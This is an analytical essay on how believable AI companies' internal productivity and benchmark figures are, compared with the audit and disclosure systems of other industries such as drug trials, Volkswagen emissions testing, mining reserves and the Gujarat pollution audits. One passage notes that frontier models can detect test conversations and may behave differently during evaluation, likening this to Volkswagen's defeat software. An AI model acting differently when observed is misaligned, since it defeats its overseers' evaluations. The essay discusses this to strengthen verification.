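When an AI company's own research staff are the customer, the company holds both the product and the customer's data. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had finished, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

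OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give agents. They may have become better at choosing, and the mix of tasks did change between March and October. Either change could have a large effect on the overall success rate, because EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If agents did only these two kinds of task, increasing the share of monitoring from a quarter to half would raise the overall rate from 38.5% to 52%, even if the agents were no more capable.

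The time bands are also estimates. If October's estimates were longer than March's for similar tasks, easier tasks would have moved into the two-to-four-hour band and raised the success rate.

If OpenAI judged success with the same kind of automated classifier as in September, small classifier errors could distort the published success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 40% of tasks, and the classifier recognises every success but also counts one in ten failures as a success. The published rate would be 46%, which is 40% plus a tenth of the remaining 60%.

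September's rates included tasks on which a person had helped, but November's did not. More than half of September's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention, so the two months' rates are not directly comparable.

To reproduce the 46%, an outsider would need every task that researchers delegated in either month, including abandoned ones, along with the agents' work and the rule for deciding where one task ended and the next began. Skilled people could then time a sample of the tasks and grade the results without seeing the classifier's verdicts. Running the March and October models on the same tasks would show how much of the increase came from better models.

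In an OpenAI survey of 101 of its researchers, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, and METR found similar answers hard to interpret in its own survey. OpenAI also reported that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If an outside customer paid that much per employee, it would be strong evidence that they valued the product. OpenAI's internal use is weaker evidence because the researchers don't pay and the company bears only the cost of running the models.

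Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. It estimated that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI had done.

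The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because one is a share of all research work and the other is a success rate on delegated tasks. Anthropic's product also did both the investigating and the rating. People could check its ratings by rating a few hundred of the tasks themselves, if Anthropic gave them the underlying records.

Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. In a LessWrong discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter gave the simplest reason. If a researcher spends half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, such as choosing what to try, then making coding ten times faster cuts a 100-hour project to 55 hours. Research is then 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research could only double in speed. Kwa's assumptions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

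When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, heavy users among its staff reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three, according to a LessWrong post by wunan. A METR researcher quoted in the post suspected that these numbers were too high. METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

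### An outside estimate of Anthropic's speed-up

METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

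The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

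Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9. But there is no comparable company without AI to measure against, so the 80% is METR's judgment, based on interviews and internal records.

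Readers can't check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

METR's access revealed a difference in wording between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was consistent with this, but many readers would have imagined a number well below two.

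Forecasters now use estimates like these. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based mainly on an estimate of how much AI was speeding up one company's research. METR's range could support very different forecasts. At 1.1 times the old pace, a year brings about 13 months' worth of past progress, and at 2.9 times, nearly three years' worth.

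### What customers gain

The companies that sell AI know more about how much customers use it than about what customers gain from it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Within OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June as in the previous November.

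Those figures are good evidence of adoption, but they don't show that OpenAI's lawyers reviewed more contracts. For a customer who pays by the token, the same increase would make the bill 13 times as large. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

OpenAI also surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 customer companies for a December 2025 report on business use. The workers said that AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it, or 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day. But these companies had already chosen to buy the product, and the workers were estimating their own time savings, as the developers in METR's study did when they got theirs badly wrong.

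Researchers with no product to sell have found smaller effects. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. In their 2025 paper, users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, or about 14 minutes a day. The records showed no measurable change in pay or hours, and the data were precise enough to make an average effect of more than about 1% unlikely.

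The Danish records don't depend on anyone's memory, and the researchers could compare workers who adopted AI with similar workers who didn't. But pay doesn't always reflect productivity. If an accountant finishes the same work in less time and uses the time saved to check it more carefully, the employer gains but the payroll doesn't change. The study also covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so it can't show what agents do for a business now.

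*Firm Data on AI*, a more recent paper by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (February 2026), surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Their firms were chosen to represent each economy rather than one seller's customers. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

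These answers are also opinions, and an executive may not notice a gain of 1% among other changes at a large firm. The survey has a better sample than OpenAI's because it includes firms that tried AI and gained nothing from it. A seller that surveys only its current customers will miss those that cancelled.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Pessimistic figures can be just as poorly supported. In summer 2025, many news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its researchers reviewed 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

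The report's own numbers don't support the headlines. It found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, which is four out of five of those that ran one.

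The researchers counted a tool as a success only if users or executives reported that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. This approach could miss savings that a company never measured, and it could count a tool as a success because a manager was enthusiastic about it. The researchers also had no comparison group.

The sample was also small for such a precise figure. If the 5% came from the 52 interviews, it represents about three organisations, and the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 16%. Project NANDA, which develops technology for AI agents, had an interest in the result because the report recommended agents that learn and remember as the remedy.

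### What cloud companies disclose

Investors in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) face the same problem on a larger scale. These companies publish their total capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, and their cloud revenue, but neither figure separates AI from everything else.

Microsoft has sometimes reported its AI revenue separately. In January 2025, it announced that its AI business had passed an annual run rate of $13 billion, or about $3.3 billion a quarter. Its capital spending in the quarter that had just ended, including leases, was $22.6 billion. Dividing the revenue by the spending would make the return look unfairly low, because some of the money went on buildings that will last for 15 years or more, some of the equipment serves ordinary cloud customers, and new data centres earn nothing until they open.

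The $13 billion is also hard to interpret, because GAAP doesn't define AI revenue. That same month, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the personal version of its Office subscription in the United States and raised the monthly price from $6.99 to $9.99. The AI revenue from each subscriber could be the extra $3, the full $9.99, or nothing for someone who never opens Copilot.

Alphabet has often reported growth without giving the amount. In October 2025, it said that revenue from products built on its generative AI models had more than tripled in a year, which could mean an increase from $100 million to more than $300 million or from $3 billion to more than $9 billion. Its cloud segment also includes office software, and the benefit of AI to its search engine appears in advertising revenue. Amazon reports its cloud business separately, but the company's capital spending also pays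 for warehouses and delivery vehicles.

Some of the cloud companies' AI revenue also comes from circular deals with AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. That revenue will last only if businesses and consumers eventually pay the AI companies enough to cover their computing bills.

Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion on AI equipment and expects it to last five years, an assumption that auditors can test only roughly. The equipment then costs $20 billion a year, and electricity and staff cost another $8 billion. If AI revenue is $30 billion a year, the company makes a profit of $2 billion. But if customers would otherwise have spent $6 billion of that on the company's older cloud services, which would have cost the company little extra to provide, the investment has added only $24 billion of revenue and loses $4 billion a year. An investor would need to know the equipment costs,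 running costs and displaced sales to tell whether the investment made or lost money, but the companies' segment accounts combine all three with other business.

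## How do other industries make a firm's own figures believable?

Sellers of computers, medicines, cars, oil and advertising also publish measurements of their own products, and most customers can't repeat them. A doctor can't rerun a drug trial, and a driver can't easily measure a car's exhaust. Each of these industries now has rules, most of them adopted after a scandal, that let someone else check the seller's figures.

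### Computing benchmarks

In the mid-1980s, computer and database companies competed to show whose system could process the most bank transactions per second. Many quoted results from a benchmark called TP1, which originated at IBM. Shanley (1998) writes in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* that TP1 inflated results by leaving out the network and the time users spend thinking, and that nobody supervised the tests. In 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others published a stricter test called DebitCredit. Companies often ran the test without the requirements that slowed their systems down, and advertised the results anyway.

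Eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988 to end this. Under its first benchmark, TPC-A, a system had to complete 90% of transactions in under two seconds. The seller had to publish the price of the whole system and put its test data in a "full disclosure report". According to the TPC, Gray had already used such a report and an independent audit for a 1987 test at the computer maker Tandem.

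In April 1993, the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database software just to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which didn't mention such features. The TPC never ruled on the accusation, but that September it banned "benchmark specials", features that are designed mainly to improve a test result and do nothing for real customers. Oracle withdrew all its TPC-A results the following year rather than test the feature against the new rule.

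The dispute also showed that the TPC could remove a bad result only after the seller had advertised it. The TPC therefore began requiring a certified auditor to approve each result before publication.

Under the TPC's current *Policies v6.20*, a new auditor normally has to score at least 85% on an exam, serve an apprenticeship and pass an interview. The auditor checks the hardware, software, prices and test runs, and may insist on visiting the site. If a rule is unclear, the auditor should choose the stricter reading. The full disclosure report includes the source code and configuration files, so rivals can look for faults. An old TPC slide, *Disclosure Requirements*, gave rivals sixty days to challenge a new result.

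A company that seriously misuses a result in its advertising pays a fine of $500 to $2,000, or up to $10,000 if it did the same in the previous four years. A single test can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies probably fear losing the result, or a press release about the violation, much more than the fine.

Auditing also didn't stop companies from getting better at the test itself. The top TPC-A score rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, but Shanley thought real performance had improved by less. Part of the increase came from companies learning from each other how best to run the benchmark.

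MLPerf, a newer set of benchmarks, measures how fast hardware and software can train or run AI models, but not how capable the models are. It relies mainly on rivals to check results. Under the rules of MLCommons, the industry body that runs it, companies submit their code and logs by the same deadline, and each must review at least one other company's submission. They have a week to file objections, which must cite the offending lines of code. A committee that includes every submitter settles the objections. Companies may vote on their own submissions because their rivals have votes too. The results are published in the fourth week.

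MLPerf also audits some results. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) tells auditors to rerun tests on the original system and treat a difference of more than 2% as material. To catch software that has stored the answers, the auditor can ask the company to alter the AI model slightly. A system that computes its answers will then give bad ones at about the same speed.

A company can enter a system that isn't on sale yet, but must later submit the finished product. If the product is slower, MLCommons marks the earlier result as invalid. Companies can skip the review, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* then require them to say that their result is unverified.

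### Medicines

Drug companies design, pay for and run most trials of their own products. In the United States, a company seeking approval based on a trial must first give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan that names the main outcome and the method of analysis. It later submits each patient's data, and FDA statisticians check its analysis. The company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the FDA or switch to a more flattering outcome afterwards. But doctors mostly learn about drugs from medical journals, which for many years had no such protection.

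In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues measured the difference. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and asked the manufacturers about any they couldn't find.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
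|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful. The FDA judged only 51% of the 74 trials successful.

The researchers also compared the size of the drugs' benefit, using this measure:

effect size = (average result on the drug − average result on placebo) ÷ standard deviation of the results

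The drugs' effect size was 0.31 across all the FDA's trials and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. If scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 8 points, an effect size of 0.31 means the drugs improved scores by about 2.5 points more than placebo, and 0.41 means about 3.3 points. The drugs did work on average, but less well than doctors had reason to believe from the journals.

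In the 11 trials published as positive despite the FDA's verdict, the drug had failed on the main outcome in the plan. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better result. Turner and colleagues had to judge for themselves what impression an article gave. They also couldn't tell whether the companies had withheld the missing trials or the journals had rejected them.

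Concern about hidden trials had already led to new rules. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children and teenagers. The next year, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that hadn't been entered in a public register at the start. A 2007 US law also required companies to post the results of many trials.

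Reporting has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials. They also accurately reported 7 of the 15 others, compared with about a tenth of the unsuccessful older trials. The gap between the journals' effect size and the FDA's fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

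Most of the remaining problem came from one drug, vilazodone. It succeeded in two trials and failed in five, and only the two successes appeared in journals. The paper lists no public registry number for any of the five failures, so an outsider would have had trouble learning that they existed.

Companies also break the 2007 law. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report results had posted none. The agency can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) found no record of a fine in the previous five years. The FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers in March. It has since sent formal noncompliance letters, the latest to Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

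Withholding data from the FDA can be a crime. In 2012, the Justice Department announced in *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* that the company would plead guilty to three charges, including one for failing to report safety data. The $3 billion also covered illegal marketing and alleged false price reports.

European regulators have traditionally seen less trial data than the FDA. *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials* explains that they rely mainly on companies' summaries and study reports, which they can't easily re-analyse. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been running a pilot in which companies voluntarily submit data on individual patients.

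### Cars

Governments limit how much pollution a car may emit and specify how to measure it, but carmakers run many of the tests. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats a sample of these tests in its own laboratory. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds.

Volkswagen exploited the fixed sequence of the emissions test. Its diesel cars had software that detected tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. During a test, the pollution controls worked fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating Volkswagen's test would have produced the same result. US carmakers already had to retest some customers' cars, but they did so in the laboratory, where the software could still detect the test.

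The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, uncovered the problem through a small outside study. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests in California. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit.

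The engineers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that they still polluted too much, and pressed the company for an explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

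The company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. An earlier settlement, which included buying cars back from their owners, was worth up to $14.7 billion. Some managers went to prison.

Regulators responded by making tests less predictable. The EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions it hadn't announced. In 2017, the European Union added road tests with portable instruments. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because traffic, hills and weather make road results vary. Since 2020, EU countries have also had to check cars already on sale, with at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

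### Oil and mining

Investors value an oil company partly by its reserves, which nobody can see. US securities rules let a company report oil as "proved" if its engineers are reasonably certain that it can extract the oil at a profit. The company's own staff usually make the estimate, using well and survey data that investors don't receive.

In January 2004, Shell cut its proved reserves by 3.9 billion barrels, or about a fifth. It had counted oil and gas that existed but did not yet meet the definition of proved reserves. For example, it had included gas equal to about half a billion barrels at Gorgon in Australia without a firm commitment to develop the field. Two months before the announcement, Shell's head of exploration had emailed the chairman that he was "sick and tired about lying" about reserves.

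According to the SEC, Shell's internal check consisted of one retired Shell engineer who worked part time, had no staff and visited each operating unit once every four years. The chairman resigned, and Shell paid about $150 million to regulators in the United States and Britain.

Under rules the SEC revised in 2008, oil and gas companies must describe the qualifications of the person in charge of their reserve estimates. They don't have to hire outside engineers, but if they say that outside engineers prepared or audited the figures, they must file the engineers' report.

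The new rules also required companies to calculate their reserves using the average oil price over twelve months instead of the price on the last day of the year. Oil cost about $45 a barrel at the end of 2008, less than half its average for that year. Under the old rule, a field that needed $60 a barrel to make a profit would have dropped out of the company's reserves. AI companies' run rates have a similar weakness because they project a year's revenue from a short period.

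Shell misclassified real oil, but the Canadian company Bre-X reported gold that didn't exist. It claimed to have found up to 71 million ounces at Busang in Indonesia, and investors valued the company at about C$6 billion. An outside laboratory tested the rock samples and outside engineers calculated the size of the deposit, but both relied on samples to which someone had added gold from elsewhere.

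Mining companies normally split each core of drilled rock lengthwise, test one half and keep the other, so that anyone who doubts a result can check it. Bre-X had crushed nearly all of its core. In March 1997, the American company Freeport-McMoRan, which was planning to join the project, drilled its own holes beside Bre-X's and found almost no gold. An independent investigation confirmed the fraud in May, but Canadian courts never convicted anyone.

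Canada introduced stricter rules in 2001. They define each category of mineral estimate and require a named "qualified person" to take responsibility for published figures. This person must be an engineer or geoscientist with at least five years' experience who belongs to a professional body that can discipline its members. The qualified person normally has to visit the site, explain how they checked the data and sign the report. For the first estimate at an important property, they must usually be independent of the company. The United States has required a qualified person for mining estimates since 2021.

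A signature wouldn't have revealed that gold had been added to Bre-X's samples. But a signatory who had to describe how they had checked the samples, and whose career depended on getting it right, would have had good reason to ask why the company had kept so little core.

### Advertising

Advertisers on Facebook rely on Facebook's own records of who saw their advertisements and for how long. In September 2016, the company admitted that it had overstated the average viewing time of videos for about two years. It had divided the total time that everyone spent watching by only the number of people who watched for at least three seconds.

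Suppose 100 people start a video. Forty leave after one second, and the other 60 watch for ten seconds each. They watch for 640 seconds in total, an average of 6.4 seconds per person. Facebook would have divided the 640 seconds by only the 60 people who watched past three seconds and reported 10.7 seconds, which is 67% too high. One large ad buyer told its clients that Facebook had overstated viewing times by 60% to 80%. If so, between 56% and 63% of viewers watched past three seconds.

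Facebook said the error hadn't affected what it charged, but advertisers may have used the figure to decide where to spend their money. A group of them sued, alleging that the figure was actually overstated by 150% to 900% and that Facebook had known about the error for more than a year. Facebook denied the allegations but agreed in 2019 to pay $40 million.

In February 2017, Facebook agreed to audits by the Media Rating Council. The US media industry had set up the council in the 1960s, after hearings in Congress revealed that television ratings were unreliable. The council writes standards for measuring audiences. Under one of them, a video advertisement counts as viewable if at least half of it is on screen for two seconds in a row. Accounting firms examine how a company collects and processes its data, and a committee of the council's members reads the firms' confidential report and votes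 on accreditation.

Accreditation is voluntary and covers only particular figures, so a platform's average viewing time could still be wrong even if the council accredits its count of advertisements shown. The council can withdraw accreditation, as it did in 2021 after the ratings company Nielsen undercounted television audiences during the pandemic. Most broadcasters and advertisers kept using Nielsen's ratings because they had no good substitute, and the council restored the national accreditation in 2023.

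### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who defines the measure | Who measures | Who sees the raw data | What follows a false figure | Failures that shaped the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing benchmarks | Industry bodies | The seller | TPC: an auditor, then the public. MLPerf: rivals, then the public | Removal of the result, small fines | Inflated TP1 and DebitCredit scores, the 1993 Oracle dispute |
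| Medicines (US) | The company, in a plan the FDA receives in advance | The company | The FDA | Refusal of approval, fines, prosecution | Unpublished trials, such as those of Paxil in children |
| Cars | Governments | The carmaker, with some tests by regulators | Regulators, and anyone who tests a car | Recalls, fines, prosecution | Volkswagen |
| Oil and mining | Securities regulators and professional bodies | The company's engineers and geologists | The company, its advisers and any qualified person | Restated figures, fines, lawsuits, professional discipline | Shell, Bre-X |
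| Advertising | The Media Rating Council | The platform | Accounting firms | Loss of accreditation, lawsuits | Television ratings in the 1960s, Facebook |

In all of these industries, the seller still does most of the measuring. Outsiders make its figures more believable by setting the definitions in advance and by examining its records or repeating some of its measurements.

Which of these checks helps depends on what is wrong with the figure. Anyone with the company's records and a clear definition could have corrected Facebook's average or Shell's reserves. Records were no help with Volkswagen or Bre-X, because the original measurements were misleading. Outsiders exposed those frauds by taking new measurements under conditions the company didn't control, and needed only three cars for Volkswagen and a few drill holes for Bre-X.

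Whether anyone imposes a penalty seems to matter more than its size. The FDA can fine a company $3.65 million for every year that it fails to post trial results, yet results are missing for nearly three in ten trials. The TPC can fine a company at most $10,000, but its members include direct competitors, who have a strong incentive to report violations.

### What transfers to frontier models

Some of these rules could apply to AI companies with little change. The TPC's ban on benchmark specials would have covered the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena but didn't release. MLPerf's rule for unreleased systems would have required OpenAI to run the finished o3 on FrontierMath and, if the model did worse, to accept that the December 2024 score was invalid. A named expert could sign a benchmark report as easily as a mining report, as long as the signature applied to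 one dated version of the model.

Long reviews would work badly for AI models. A company that replaces its model every month or two could retire one before a sixty-day challenge period ends, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* publishes results only about every six months. TPC auditors save time by checking only the parts of a system that have changed since the last audit. That works for a server with a new processor, but further training can change a model's behaviour on tasks that the company never meant to affect, so an examiner can't safely assume that any of the old results still hold.

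Tight tolerances are also a problem, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model always solves 70 of them, always fails 10 and has an even chance of solving each of the other 20. Its average score is 80, so MLPerf's 2% tolerance would allow a difference of 1.6 points. Two runs, both conducted honestly, would differ by more than that about 64% of the time. If the company and the auditor each averaged ten runs, their results would agree to within 1.6 points about nine times in ten, but at ten times the cost.

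Averaging doesn't help with differences between prompts. European regulators could describe normal driving by setting ranges for speed, temperature and altitude, but nobody has an equivalent description of normal use for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and handles complaints. An auditor who confirms a score on one set of prompts learns little about how the model responds to a different set.

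Registration works in medicine partly because trials are slow, expensive and hard to hide. A drug company needs hospitals, patients and ethics committees to run one. But an AI company can run a benchmark privately in a few hours, look at the score, and then register the test as if it hadn't run it yet. Registration would make the result more believable if the company had never seen the questions.

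The checks on cars depend on the product being in customers' hands. Volkswagen couldn't secretly change a car that the engineers in West Virginia had already borrowed, but most frontier models run on computers that the AI company or its cloud partners control. The company could alter a model after a test, or give a known tester a better version. The model might also behave differently during a test without the company intending it. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Regulators could catch Volkswagen's software by driving the car on a road, but testing a model realistically requires prompts that the model can't tell from a customer's.

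## Does an audit work when the audited firm picks and pays the auditor?

Many outside examiners in these industries work for the company whose figures they check. A computer maker pays its TPC auditor, and a mining company chooses the engineer who signs its report. An examiner who reports bad news may not get hired again. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from scandals, but economists have also tested the effect in a randomized experiment on factories in Gujarat, India.

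### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the factory and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could take away its licence for a false report.

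*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about $480 for an audit that would usually cost about $800 to do properly. Auditors and factory owners said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their sample was 473 factories, most of them textile plants, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

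- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lottery, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a common pool, whatever the readings showed.
- Engineers from technical colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

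The researchers calculated accuracy from this difference, averaged over the pollutants:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

Auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.3 standard deviations too low on average, an error of −0.3. The researchers measured this by also sending the college engineers to a sample of factories under that system near the end of the second year. The auditors there had no warning that anyone would check their work.

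At those factories, the auditors reported that about 84% of readings were within the legal limits, but the engineers found that only 56% were. The auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors also reported that 73% of factories were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range.

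The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems. They reported more pollution at factories under the new system than at those under the old one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less than the others. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

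The share of pollution readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Honest reports led mainly the dirtiest factories to cut their pollution, probably because the regulator punished those factories most. It threatened to close factories or cut off their power in over 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

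### What the experiment can't separate

Every factory under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The new fee was also nearly twice the old one, so some auditors may have reported honestly because they could now afford to take the measurements, or because they didn't want to lose a well-paid job.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later than the rest. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations under the new system, with no similar jump under the old one. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing, so something else could have changed then too.

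Duflo and colleagues also thought some parts would fail on their own. If factories still chose their auditors, repeat measurements would do little, because factories would keep hiring auditors known to be lenient. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and still invent readings. Choosing auditors by lottery wouldn't help if the fee was too low to pay for the work.

The experiment lasted only two years. If it had run longer, the engineers who repeated the measurements might have started colluding with the auditors. Measuring waste water is also much simpler than auditing a multinational company, and financial auditors usually have more to lose.

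### Failures in finance

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its risky accounting. They noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it as a client. Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen took him off Enron's work. That November, Enron cut its reported profits for past years by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

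EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had failed to make the basic check of asking a bank in Singapore directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and had relied on documents from the company and a trustee. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years.

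But another auditor that Wirecard paid helped expose the fraud. After newspaper reports questioned the company's profits, its supervisory board hired KPMG for a special investigation. KPMG announced in April 2020 that it couldn't get enough evidence to confirm much of the business. KPMG was testing specific allegations in public view and had no past approvals of Wirecard's accounts to defend.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They grade the risk that a borrower won't repay, and since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid for the grade. Before 2008, a bank selling a package of mortgages could ask several agencies for a preliminary grade and pay only the one it chose. Moody's gave its top grade to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

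The agencies had also made an honest mistake in their models by assuming that house prices wouldn't fall sharply across the whole United States at once. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the conflict of interest affected ratings too. In one, an agency's monitoring staff judged complex debt more accurately than the staff who dealt with customers, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared the grades that two agencies, one paid by borrowers and one by investors, gave the same companies. Their grades differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

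### The case for letting companies choose

An audit firm caught approving a client's false accounts can lose all its other clients. Suppose a firm has 100 clients that pay the same fee. If it refuses to approve one client's false accounts, it loses that client and 1% of its revenue. If it approves them and the public finds out, it may lose all its revenue. Approving them is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below about 1%. An audit team in Gujarat could serve at most 15 factories, so for a firm with one full team the threshold is about 7%.

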